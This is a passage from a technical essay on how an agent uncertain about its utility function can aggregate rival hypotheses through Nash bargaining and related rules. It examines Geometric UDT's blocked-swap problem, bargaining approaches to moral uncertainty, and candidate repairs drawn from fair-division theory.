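where b is any number and none of the weights a_i is negative. The theorem does not say how to choose the weights. It also allows some of them to be zero, and Johannes Treutlein notes in an online comment that the choice is then sure to be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

With positive weights, the moon hypotheses cannot block the swap. Let a_1 and a_2 be the weights on rainbows and puppies, and a_3 and a_4 the weights on the blue moon and the bare moon. The swap adds 50a_1 + 90a_2 to the sum and changes nothing else. In general, if hypotheses 3 and 4 are opposed, then V_4 = −cV_3 + d for some positive c, and together they contribute

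a_3 V_3 + a_4 V_4 = (a_3 − c a_4) V_3 + a_4 d.

The pair therefore has the same effect as one hypothesis with weight a_3 − c a_4. If this weight is zero, the two cancel and only the other hypotheses affect the decision.

The agent sacrifices one of the two hypotheses unless their weighted terms cancel. In the blocked swap c is 1, so they cancel when the weights are equal. Suppose instead that the agent gives the blue-moon hypothesis a probability of 0.26 and the bare-moon hypothesis 0.24. Because the paint doesn't affect utility under any other hypothesis, this difference of 0.02 is enough to make the agent paint the moon in every world. Utility under the bare-moon hypothesis then falls from 0.5 to 0, as it would if the agent had never considered that hypothesis. The choice also depends on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility under the bare-moon hypothesis makes c equal to 2,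 and the agent then leaves the moon bare in every world.

### Weights that depend on the options

*A fungibility theorem* starts from Pareto-optimality instead of a utility function. Its author, a forum writer called Nisan, credits the result about weighted sums to Stuart Armstrong and offers it as advice to people torn between several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilization. If their way of deciding does not maximize any weighted sum of these values, some other policy would give them more of at least one and no less of the rest. The weights determine how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

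Wei Dai objected in a comment that different sets of options may need different weights. For example, suppose two hypotheses must divide a plot of land, and giving a share x to the first produces gains of x for the first and 1 − x for the second. The Nash solution is an equal split. This split maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal, since otherwise the sum is highest when one side gets all the land. On a second plot, land is twice as productive for the first hypothesis, so the gains are 2x and 1 − x. The Nash solution is still an equal split, but it now maximizes the weighted sum only if the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so no single pair of weights allows both choices.

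Nisan replied that a person with a prior over the situations they might face has only one choice to make, a policy for all of them. Suppose the agent will face one of the two plots, at even odds. If it splits whichever plot it faces equally between the hypotheses, the expected gains are 0.75 for the first hypothesis and 0.5 for the second. If it instead gives the productive plot to the first hypothesis and the ordinary plot to the second, the expected gains are 1 and 0.5, which is a Pareto improvement. The equal splits are therefore Pareto-optimal individually but not as a combined policy.

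Dai answered that the agent could apply the bargaining procedure to the prior, just once. The result would be Pareto-optimal in Nisan's sense, but a different prior would still lead to different weights. As with the fair prior, the agent would have to find the bargain first, so it would gain nothing by then maximizing the weighted sum. Dai and Nisan both seem to be right. Nisan's reply is a good argument for bargaining over whole policies, as Geometric UDT does, but it does not show that the agent should start from a set of weights.

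Another commenter doubted that Pareto improvements are always desirable. Suppose someone can have 100 units each of food and water, or toss a coin for 1,000 units of one and none of the other. The coin toss gives a higher expected amount of each, 500 units, but whoever takes it soon dies of hunger or thirst. This is a good objection to treating food and water as separate values, since each is useful only with the other. It does not apply to utility hypotheses, because each is a candidate account of everything that matters. If survival takes both food and water, the correct hypothesis already includes that fact.

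### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which is how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The most popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the average of how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by one's credence in the theory. This is UDT's average applied to moral theories, so it treats opposed theories as described above. Another proposal, "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory one finds most probable. In the blocked swap, someone whose favourite was the blue-moon hypothesis would paint the moon everywhere and be indifferent to the swap. This proposal therefore shares Geometric UDT's failure and also requires the same sacrifice as averaging.

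Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a third proposal, the Nash solution with credences as exponents. The formula is the same as in Demski's version with exponents, but they have no updateful policy to use as the BATNA. Moral theories cannot literally walk away from a negotiation, so there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. They list several possible disagreement points:

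- the "anti-utopia" point, which combines the worst available utility under each theory, considering either all the options or only the Pareto-optimal ones;
- the "random dictator" point, a lottery that gives each theory's favourite option a probability equal to the credence in that theory;
- a point fixed in some other way, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality.

Whether exactly opposed theories block an agreement depends on the choice of disagreement point. They block it, as in Geometric UDT, if that point is something the agent could do, including a lottery. The random dictator point meets this condition, and so does doing nothing if that is an option.

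The anti-utopia point does not have this problem because no single policy has to produce it. The worst utility under each moon hypothesis is 0, but no policy scores 0 under both. If the agent paints the moon in a share m of the worlds, the gains are m and 1 − m, and both can be positive. The worst utilities under the rainbow and puppy hypotheses are also 0. Without exponents, the swap with the moon painted in half the worlds has a product of

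150 × 180 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6,750,

compared with 2,250 for following the evidence. No policy has a larger product, so the agent makes the swap.

It also compromises between the moon hypotheses more than averaging does. With credences of 0.26 and 0.24 as exponents, it would paint the moon in 52% of the worlds instead of all of them. Using the anti-utopia point also solves the problem of a hypothesis whose utility is already at its maximum, such as the daisy hypothesis, because its gain is now measured from its worst outcome. But a theory that ranks all options equally still prevents the method from choosing between them, because that theory's gain is always zero.

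In exchange, the agent loses Demski's guarantee. For example, if the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of three quarters in the nosy version of the puppies and rainbows story, bargaining from the anti-utopia point with these exponents gives rainbows three quarters of the two universes combined. Utility under the puppy hypothesis is then 45, whereas following the evidence would have given 90.

The anti-utopia point also doesn't require the theories to agree on much. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a case where a little agreement is enough even if the disagreement point is something the agent could do. Jane is giving away her savings and is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which favours extra births, and anti-natalism, which opposes them. She could fund a fertility charity that leads to two more births, or a contraception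 charity that leads to two fewer. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel. Both theories rank malaria nets below their preferred charity but above doing nothing, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend everything on nets.

Suppose the fertility charity is worth 1 under utilitarianism and −1 under anti-natalism, the contraception charity the reverse, and the nets 0.01 under both. At even odds, averaging also leads Jane to fund the nets. But if her credence in utilitarianism rises to 51%, the fertility charity averages 0.02, more than the nets' 0.01, so she gives it everything. If she instead uses the Nash solution, with her credences as exponents and a division of the money in proportion to her credences as the disagreement point, she spends about 98% on nets and 2% on fertility. In this example, bargaining is much less sensitive than averaging to a small change in credence.

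### One decision at a time

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection to bargaining is that its advice depends on how a person divides up their decisions. In their example, Jenny gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a fixed sum to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. Each pair below lists the utility under utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

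| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, from the anti-utopia point, she tosses a coin for each. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and the expected utility is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over the two decisions together, she lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both.

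The theories are exactly opposed on each decision taken alone. A trade between them is possible only when Jenny combines the decisions, because the money matters far more under utilitarianism and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. Averaging recommends the same two actions whether or not she combines them, as long as the theories treat the two issues as separate.

In principle, Geometric UDT avoids the objection because it bargains once, over a policy for everything the agent will ever do. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that nobody can model all their decisions at once, and they see no privileged way to divide them into smaller problems. A real machine would have the same difficulty, and dividing its policy into separate bargains would also create opposed pairs that did not exist in the whole problem.

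Their other main complaint concerns risk. Suppose that someone is unsure whether to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity, and utility under each theory is proportional to the money its charity receives. The Nash solution can recommend splitting the money, as many people would like to do. But it then ranks a weighted coin toss to decide which charity gets all the money as equally good, because the expected utility under each theory is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be content with the coin toss.

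Bargaining better resists "fanaticism", in which a very improbable theory determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. In one example, a woman is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes most of her life to them because there are about 10^19. With two options and anti-utopia as the disagreement point, bargaining selects the option favored by a theory with 1% credence with a probability of only 1%, however high that theory's stakes.

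Other disagreement points can remove this protection. Suppose that under the probable theory, disagreement is worse than either option by about a thousand times the difference between them, while under the improbable theory, disagreement is no worse than the less preferred option. A small concession then hardly changes the probable theory's gain over disagreement in percentage terms, and the Nash solution selects the improbable theory's preferred option with certainty, even though that theory has only 1% credence.

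In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they instead called it an open question which was better.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws on the "parliamentary approach" of Nick Bostrom and others, in which moral theories act like delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and study only the bargaining. A parliament's decision on the blocked swap would depend on its rules. If delegates voted on the swap alone and indifferent delegates abstained, it would pass unopposed. If it needed the active support of every delegation, it would fail because the moon delegates would have no reason to vote for it.

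### Bargaining between distant agents

The distant civilizations in Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* cooperate without contact. If one decides to help the others, that is evidence that the others will help it in return. They cannot negotiate, so each has to work out by itself what agreement they would reach. An agent that bargains on behalf of its own utility hypotheses has a similar task.

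Treutlein shows that when each civilization's options form a set with a smooth boundary, their choices are jointly Pareto-optimal only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. Suppose one civilization could produce three more units for Bob by giving up one for Alice, while another could produce one more for Alice by giving up two for Bob. If both did so, Alice would break even and Bob would gain one. By the same reasoning, a machine that acts in several possible worlds should trade rainbows for puppies at the same rate in all of them.

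One way to choose the weights is to rescale each party's utilities to have the same variance across outcomes, and then add them up. This would help with opposed hypotheses, because exact opposites would cancel whenever they are equally probable, whatever their original scales.

Treutlein rejects the method because it can leave a party worse off than it would be without cooperation. In the example, two agents each have two actions, and if each does what is best for itself, both get 0. If only the first agent switches, it gets −1 and the second gets 3. If only the second switches, the first gets −3 and the second gets −1. If both switch, the first gets −4 and the second gets 2. The two agents' utilities have equal variance, so the method picks the outcome with the largest sum, 3 − 1 = 2. This gives the first agent −1 instead of 0, and Treutlein argues that a rational agent would refuse to cooperate.

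The example shows that normalizing can impose a sacrifice. But the first agent can never get more than 0, so no trade could benefit it. Treutlein's main case for the Nash solution assumes that everyone can gain, which rules out this example. Bargaining would protect the first agent here by leaving everything as it was.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution because it follows from plausible conditions and because it emerges from a model in which parties take turns making offers, as the risk of negotiations breaking down at each step approaches zero. These properties make it a natural guess about what distant strangers would choose. A single agent combining its own utility hypotheses doesn't need to guess what others will choose, so this is a weaker reason for it to use the Nash solution.

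Another of Treutlein's reasons applies better here. If some parties keep what the Nash solution gives them while the others renegotiate, the others have no reason to change anything. The economist Terje Lensberg used this condition, called multilateral stability, to derive the solution. If we extend the condition to the blocked swap, it counts against doing nothing, because renegotiation between the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, with the utilities of the two moon hypotheses held fixed, would lead to the swap.

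In discussing disagreement points, Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution that would do the same. It multiplies only the gains of parties that can gain without making anyone worse off, but still requires that nobody end up below the disagreement point. In the blocked swap, this leaves the moon hypotheses out of the product, but the agent still can't make either of them worse off.

The model also shows how quickly gains from trade can shrink. In the toy examples there are two kinds of civilization with different values. Each divides its resources between the two sets of values, and thinks any other civilization is of the opposite kind with probability q. If q is small, most of the help it gives goes to civilizations unlike those it expects to exist, so cooperation is worth less to it. For hypotheses, this is equivalent to giving other worlds a weight of k = q/(1 − q). When utility is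 the square root of resources, each side gains

√(1 + k²) − 1

as a fraction of what it would have had otherwise. For small k, this is about k²/2. The gain falls with the square of k because each side gives less to the other and also benefits less from what it receives. With logarithmic utility and plentiful resources, the gain falls more slowly. The table assumes a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

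| Probability q of the other kind | Equivalent weight k | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1/9 | 0.6% | 9% |

So a bargain between slightly nosy hypotheses may yield very little, even when nothing blocks it. An agent designer would want to know this before complicating the design with bargaining.

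### Agreement for opposite reasons

All of these methods treat a change that everyone prefers as an improvement. The philosopher Philippe Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015) that this is sometimes a mistake. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people are deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group wants the traditional way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to destroy it. The other wants to keep it and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups disagree in both their beliefs and their values. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and denies that it gives an outside observer any reason to support the bridge.

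The argument extends to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make life more convenient. One group welcomes the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. Mongin thinks their agreement is still spurious, because an observer would have to decide which group's reasons were better.

By this standard, the swap between rainbows and puppies is spurious too, because it produces more of both and each hypothesis values only one. But Demski's agent, unlike Mongin's observer, believes that one of its hypotheses is correct, and the swap raises expected utility whichever one that is. The agent therefore has a reason to make the swap without deciding between the hypotheses.

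Conflicting beliefs are a more serious problem. Suppose the blue-moon hypothesis comes with a probability of 0.8 that next winter will be mild, and the bare-moon hypothesis with a probability of 0.2. The agent could paint the moon if the winter is mild and leave it bare otherwise. Each hypothesis's preferred outcome then has a probability of 0.8 according to the beliefs paired with that hypothesis, up from 0.5 under the BATNA. Both gains are now 0.3, so the moon hypotheses no longer block the swap. Combining the swap with this bet gives a Nash product of 50 × 90 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 405.

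But the bet does not reconcile the two hypotheses. For any single probability q of a mild winter, the expected gains under the two hypotheses are q − 0.5 and 0.5 − q, which sum to zero, so the bet is an improvement under at most one of them.

Whether the bet is a real improvement depends on where the two probabilities come from. Both might come from the agent's own prior, which gives a mild winter probability 0.8 if people want a blue moon and 0.2 if they want a bare one. A mild winter is then evidence that people want a blue moon. If the hypotheses are local, the agent will do the right thing with probability 0.8 whichever hypothesis is correct, just as it would with a signal that is right 80% of the time. This is ordinary value learning, and the bet is a real improvement under both hypotheses.

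The probabilities might instead be rival views about the weather that happen to accompany rival values, for example if designers gave the machine several candidate priors and utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin describes a related theorem about an observer who respects unanimity and has one set of beliefs and one utility function. When people differ in both beliefs and values, such an observer generally has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values.

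An agent can avoid that result by adding up expected utilities that use different beliefs, but its priorities will then shift as it learns. After a mild winter, each hypothesis's effective weight is its original weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to a mild winter. If the original weights were equal, the blue-moon hypothesis now counts four times as much as the bare-moon one. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies such shifts in machines whose several owners must negotiate over what the machine will do.

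Demski's defence of the swap also works for the bet if each set of values can be correct only together with the beliefs that accompany it. But the people who want a blue moon may well be wrong about the weather. If a blue moon is the correct value and the probability of a mild winter is really 0.2, the agent will paint the moon with probability 0.2, whereas under the BATNA it would have painted it with probability 0.5. The agent can check for this by adding hypotheses that combine each set of values with each set of beliefs. With all four combinations included, the bet gains 0.3 under two of them and loses 0.3 under the other two, so it is not a Pareto improvement. But the blue-moon and bare-moon hypotheses that share a view of the weather are exact opposites, so adding these combinations removes the spurious agreement but also brings back the conflict that blocks the swap.

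## Repairs that keep every hypothesis protected

Demski expected that the rule's indifference "can probably be improved upon" but did not propose a general repair. In May 2026, Demski edited the LessWrong index page for the line of work that Macé and colleagues started, and the page lists nothing later than *Geometric UDT*. But several candidate repairs come from bargaining theory and the study of fair division, and a few more from small changes to Demski's formula.

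A repair should preserve Demski's guarantee that the agent's expected utility under every hypothesis is at least what the updateful policy would give. It should lead the agent to make the blocked swap, which gains 50 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis and changes nothing under the two opposed moon hypotheses. Ideally, it should also handle the nearly opposed case, where Geometric UDT spends two thirds of its spare resources on telescopes and only a third on gardens, however small the value ε of telescopes is.

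### Counting only the hypotheses that can gain

The most direct repair is to leave a hypothesis out of the product if its gain is zero at every admissible policy, since including it would make every product zero. The omitted hypothesis is still protected because the agent considers only admissible policies.

Let A be the set of hypotheses that gain at some admissible policy. The agent chooses the admissible policy with the largest product of gains over A, and keeps the BATNA if A is empty. This would achieve little if some hypotheses in A could gain only when others in A did not, since the product would then still be zero. Lotteries rule this out:

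1. For each hypothesis i in A, take an admissible policy π_i at which i gains.
2. Let the agent pick one of these policies at random, with equal chances.
3. Under hypothesis i, the lottery's gain is the average of the gains from all the policies. None of them is negative, and the one from π_i is positive, so the average is positive.
4. The lottery is therefore admissible, and every hypothesis in A gains from it.

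By definition, A contains any group of hypotheses that can all gain at one admissible policy. So A is the unique largest such group, and the agent never has to choose which of several groups to favour. It can find A by maximizing each hypothesis's gain separately over the admissible policies and checking which maximum gains are positive.

The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal. Any Pareto improvement on it would also be admissible, so it could not help a hypothesis outside A. It would have to raise the gain of some hypothesis in A without lowering any other's. That would increase the product of gains over A, which the chosen policy already maximizes.

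In the blocked swap, A contains the rainbow and puppy hypotheses. The agent makes the full swap and paints the moon in half of the worlds, as before. The daisy hypothesis, the hypothesis that nothing matters, and the three hypotheses whose paint preferences form a cycle also drop out of the product. If one hypothesis disvalues puppies exactly as much as another values them, only the rainbow hypothesis can gain, and the agent now makes the Pareto improvement that benefits the rainbow hypothesis.

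With this repair, the blocked swap also has a sensible fair prior again. The agent's policy is optimal under weights proportional to 1/50 for rainbows and 1/90 for puppies, with any equal weights on the two moon hypotheses.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses the same restricted product for civilizations. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) use a closely related rule for fair division in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*. They divide indivisible goods, such as jewellery, by maximizing the product of people's utilities. If every division has a product of zero, they first find a largest set of people who can all receive something they value, then maximize the product of those people's utilities. They prove that the result is Pareto-optimal in this case too.

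Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX*, show why the first stage is necessary. Two people want only the first of three indivisible goods, and a third person wants only the other two. At least one of the first two people always gets nothing they want, so the product of utilities is zero for every division. Giving all three goods to the third person, who has no use for the first, therefore scores the same as a sensible division.

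This example differs from the blocked swap in two ways that matter when the parties are hypotheses. First, its zeros come from indivisibility, and a lottery for the first good would remove them, but the blocked swap's zeros remain even with lotteries. Second, nobody in these division problems can end up below zero, so the first stage cannot hurt the people it leaves out. If the agent applied the first stage to the blocked swap without requiring admissible policies, it would find two largest sets, each containing rainbows, puppies and one moon hypothesis, and it would sacrifice the other moon hypothesis.

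Caragiannis and colleagues call the zero case highly unlikely in practice. But it is probably common for an agent with many hypotheses, since one fully satisfied or indifferent hypothesis is enough to cause it.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, give a reason to think the restricted product is not just an ad hoc fix. They study how to divide a "manna" of items that may include both goods and chores. One well-known method gives everyone the same budget and finds prices at which their purchases exactly use up the items. They call people "attracted" if some share of the items would benefit them, and "repulsed" if they can do no better than receive nothing. When all the attracted people can benefit while the repulsed get zero utility, this method maximizes the product of utilities over the attracted people alone.

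The daisy hypothesis is like a repulsed person, because its largest possible gain is zero. Each moon hypothesis could gain if the agent ignored the other, so both count as attracted, but they cannot gain together. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that every problem they study either lets all the attracted people benefit, makes zero for everyone the best possible outcome, or forces someone to lose. The blocked swap fits none of these cases. Their proof relies on giving different items to different people, whereas all the hypotheses share one policy. The theorem therefore supports leaving out satisfied hypotheses, but it does not cover opposed ones.

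The main drawback of the repair is a larger jump in the nearly opposed case. For every positive ε, all three hypotheses can gain, so the agent spends a third of its resources on gardens, as Geometric UDT does. At ε = 0, only the garden hypothesis can gain, so the agent spends everything on gardens. A rounding error in ε could change how the agent spends two thirds of its resources.

Designers could leave out hypotheses that can gain only a little, say less than 1% of the difference between their best and worst outcomes. This only moves the jump, from ε = 0 to about ε = 0.02.

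### Probabilities as exponents

Demski's version, which uses probabilities as exponents, has a precedent in a 1977 result by Ehud Kalai. As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) describes it, any bargaining method that satisfies all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment maximizes a product in which each gain has a positive exponent. Kalai also showed that such a problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with more players. If the garden hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 and the moon hypotheses have 0.01 each, the agent can act as if 98 players wanted gardens and one player stood for each moon hypothesis.

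Adding players does not help when any of them has a gain of zero, so exponents alone cannot unblock the swap. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), which defines the weighted solution, avoids this case by assuming that every agreement gives all players positive utility.

Exponents are much more useful when combined with the restricted product. With the probabilities above, the agent spends 98% on gardens for every positive ε and 100% at ε = 0. The jump at ε = 0 shrinks from two thirds of the resources to 2%, which is the combined probability of the moon hypotheses. If ten nearly opposed pairs shared that 2%, gardens would still receive 98%, compared with less than 5% without exponents.

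The agent then gives nearly opposed hypotheses little influence only if they are improbable. If each moon hypothesis had a probability of 0.45, gardens would get 10%, less than the third they get without exponents. Exponents also don't affect which hypotheses can gain, so the agent has to work out A with or without them.

### Why another fallback policy does not help

Choosing a different BATNA cannot unblock the swap when the hypotheses include exact opposites, even though the gains depend on the BATNA. The proof that exact opposites make every Nash product zero assumes only that the agent could follow the BATNA, so it applies equally to Thompson sampling, doing nothing, or a lottery between them.

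A different fallback policy can help when the blocking hypotheses are not opposed. If the BATNA left a tenth of daisy-world without daisies, the agent could improve on it under the daisy hypothesis, which would then no longer block the swap. But the agent would be making that improvement possible by guaranteeing less utility under that hypothesis to begin with.

Appel's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for a better fallback for a different reason. In the method Appel criticizes, each of two players chooses the fallback that maximizes its own utility minus the other's, and they then share the surplus equally. This rewards players for inventing ways to hurt each other. A player who acquires a harmful option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. Appel suggests fallbacks in which each player does what is best for itself, given what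 the other does. There may be many such fallbacks, and Appel admits to having no principled way to choose among them.

One commenter replied that an updateless player could reasonably adopt a threatening policy because the other side would respond to it. This is a problem for bargains between agents, but not for bargains between utility hypotheses, which do not choose strategies. The updateful policy is already a non-threatening fallback, since the agent does not design it to score badly under any hypothesis.

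### Measuring gains from below the BATNA

To get a positive product with exact opposites, the agent has to measure gains from a list of utilities that no policy could produce. It can do this by adding the same amount of slack δ to every gain and choosing the policy that maximizes

(g_1(π) + δ) × (g_2(π) + δ) × … × (g_n(π) + δ),

with no hypothesis losing more than δ. In the blocked swap, a slack of 1 gives the BATNA a product of 1 and the swap a product of 51 × 91 × 1 × 1 = 4,641. Painting the moon more or less often only lowers the product, so the agent makes the swap and leaves the moon alone.

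In the nearly opposed case, the best choice for a given amount z of telescopes still splits their benefit evenly between the moon hypotheses. The product becomes

(δ + εz/2)² × (1 − z + δ).

At z = 0, spending a little more on telescopes raises the logarithm of this product at the rate ε/δ − 1/(1 + δ). That rate is zero or negative when ε is at most δ/(1 + δ), so the agent spends everything on gardens in that range and its allocation does not jump at ε = 0. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. Above it, the agent gradually shifts resources to telescopes, which get 40% at ε = 0.2.

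Allowing slack weakens the guarantee. In the original nosy example of puppies and rainbows, where following the evidence was the only admissible outcome, a slack of 10 leads the agent to make slightly more rainbows. It gains about 0.56 under the rainbow hypothesis and loses 0.5 under the puppy hypothesis. The policy shifts toward rainbows because of the units chosen, in which a universe of rainbows is worth 100 and a universe of puppies 90. Slack proportional to each hypothesis's range of utilities, 20 and 18 in this case, would have left the policy unchanged.

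An agent can also add slack δ to each gain in the product and still refuse any policy that is worse than the BATNA under some hypothesis. Every admissible policy then has a positive product, so a Pareto improvement always raises the product, and the full guarantee still holds. Depending on the size of δ, this version approximates one of two other repairs. As δ approaches zero, it becomes the product over A, because hypotheses outside A contribute the same factor δ to every admissible policy. If δ is much larger than all the gains, log(g_i + δ) is close to log δ + g_i/δ, so the agent nearly maximizes the plain sum of the gains.

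The full guarantee rules out any option that does worse under even one hypothesis, however small the loss. Every repair that keeps the guarantee has this drawback, and a positive product does not fix it. Suppose that under the bare-moon hypothesis telescopes have no value and gardens are slightly bad, so that its gain is −εy − x, where y is the amount spent on gardens and x is the shift towards a blue moon. Protecting the blue-moon hypothesis rules out a negative x. Protecting the bare-moon hypothesis then rules out any spending on gardens, even if ε is one in a billion.

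Slack without the guarantee removes such vetoes. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the agent spends everything on gardens, which causes a loss of 0.0005 under each moon hypothesis. Some designers might well accept such a small loss, but they would have to decide in advance how much loss is acceptable under each hypothesis.

### Worst outcomes and outside options

The agent can avoid choosing an arbitrary amount of slack by measuring gains from each hypothesis's worst outcome, which is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's anti-utopia point, while still considering only admissible policies. The swap is admissible and has the largest product of gains measured from that point, so the agent makes it and keeps Demski's guarantee.

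In the nearly opposed case, the worst outcomes are −1 under each moon hypothesis and 0 under the garden hypothesis. The agent maximizes

(1 + εz/2)² × (1 − z),

and spends everything on gardens for every ε up to 1. The large disagreement about the moon now counts. Both moon hypotheses are already far above their worst outcomes, so a tiny further benefit hardly changes their factors.

This version does not depend on units, but it fails if the BATNA already gives one opposed hypothesis its worst outcome. Suppose the updateful policy averages over the hypotheses and paints the moon in every world because the blue-moon hypothesis is slightly more probable. No admissible policy can then paint less, so the factor for the bare-moon hypothesis is always zero, which blocks the swap again. The agent could avoid this by leaving out hypotheses that cannot gain, as in the first repair.

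A more worrying feature is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. The agent does less to benefit a hypothesis when it could do more damage under that hypothesis. For example, when ε = 0.5, the agent spends everything on gardens. Suppose it could also start a fire that would be worth −9 under the garden hypothesis and would not matter under the others. The garden factor then rises from 1 − z to 10 − z. Giving up all the gardens now lowers this factor only from 10 to 9, so the agent spends everything on telescopes.

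The agent can ignore the fire if it measures gains from the worst Pareto-optimal outcome, the narrower form of the anti-utopia point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests something similar for civilizations, with each one's disagreement utility set to the best it could achieve if the others responded in the Pareto-optimal way that is worst for it. But if another hypothesis in the prior values fires even slightly, starting one may be Pareto-optimal, and then the agent can no longer ignore it.

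Bargaining theorists have also distinguished between the baseline for measuring gains and the minimum each party must receive. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish between a person's payoff while no agreement is in place and the payoff of leaving to do something else. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and the first could leave and earn $4. If they subtract the $4 before splitting the rest equally, the first gets $7. If they treat the $4 only as a minimum, each gets $5, since that is already more than the first could earn by leaving. If the first could earn $6 by leaving, treating that as a minimum would give them exactly $6.

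*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends this idea to groups that could leave together. It shows that, under a set of axioms, the solution maximizes a product of players' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, while group threats act only as constraints. Raising one player's disagreement payoff generally changes the division even when the agreement is far better for everyone, but a group's threat matters only if the group would otherwise leave.

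The analogy supports using the updateful policy as a minimum and measuring gains from another point, but it does not identify which one. Vohra and Ray assume that some outcome is strictly better than disagreement for every person, so their theorem excludes the blocked swap if the BATNA is the disagreement point. The swap meets this assumption if the worst-outcome point is used instead. However, their disagreement payoffs are fixed features of the situation and, unlike the worst-outcome point, do not change when someone adds a terrible option.

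Ray and Vohra also point out that if a person's disagreement payoff and outside option are the same, the requirement that units not matter means that this payoff must be subtracted. Demski's agent has only one natural fallback, so its designers would need an independent reason to introduce a second.

### Expected utility with a minimum for each hypothesis

If the guarantee is the main aim, the agent can maximize expected utility under its honest prior, choosing only among admissible policies, instead of bargaining over the gains. Like plain averaging, this rule never passes up a Pareto improvement if every hypothesis has positive probability. In the blocked swap with equal probabilities, it makes the full swap. If the blue-moon hypothesis then becomes slightly more probable, the rule cannot sacrifice the bare-moon hypothesis, as plain averaging can.

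In the nearly opposed case with equal probabilities, the agent spends everything on gardens as long as ε is below 1. Most people would probably want this, but it relies on a common scale of utility. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the designers multiply all the utilities under the blue-moon hypothesis by 10,000. Spending everything on telescopes and shifting the moon by 0.001 then gains 10 under that hypothesis, while gardens would gain only 1, so gardens get nothing. Maximizing the Nash product would give the same allocation before and after this rescaling.

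One hypothesis can also get all the gains. If the rainbow hypothesis is three times as probable as the puppy hypothesis in the blocked swap, the agent uses half of rainbow-world for puppies and everything else for rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis then gains 100, while the puppy hypothesis gets only its BATNA value of 90 and so gains nothing. The gains change abruptly with the probabilities. When the rainbow hypothesis has between about 38% and 64% of the probability that the two hypotheses share, it gains 50 and the puppy hypothesis gains 90. Just above that range, the gains are 100 for rainbows and 0 for puppies, and below it they are 0 for rainbows and 120 for puppies.

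Spliddit, a website for dividing rent, goods and other things fairly, used a similar rule. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that the site first found the highest level of fairness it could guarantee, then maximized the total of everyone's points. A user tried it with three people and five equally valuable items, and one person got three items while the others got one each. The fairness requirement guaranteed each person only one item, and the total was the same no matter who got the other two. Maximizing the product of everyone's points instead gives two people two items each, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. The site switched to maximizing the product in May 2016.

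This is a good argument for using the product when the gains are split between people who will compare their shares. It is less convincing for hypotheses, since only one of them is correct and nobody will resent an unequal split. An agent that trusts both its probabilities and its common scale has little reason to even out the gains. But Demski argued for bargaining partly on the grounds that the agent should not have to trust them that much.

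### Other bargaining solutions

The agent could also replace the Nash solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had, or the egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain, as large as possible. In the blocked swap, at least one moon hypothesis gains zero or less whatever the agent does, so the common fraction and the common gain are both zero. Neither solution ranks the swap above the BATNA.

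An agent that chooses by the worst case is also indifferent among the admissible policies, because the smallest gain is zero at each of them. This rule suits the Knightian uncertainty that Demski raises in a comment under *Geometric UDT*.

Suppose instead that the agent considers a range of priors that each give every hypothesis a probability of at least 0.01, and judges an admissible policy by its lowest expected gain across them. The swap then scores at least 0.01 × 50 + 0.01 × 90 = 1.4, while the BATNA scores zero. In the nearly opposed case, this agent spends everything on gardens for every ε up to about 0.02. It still needs a common utility scale, and its designers must choose the minimum probability.

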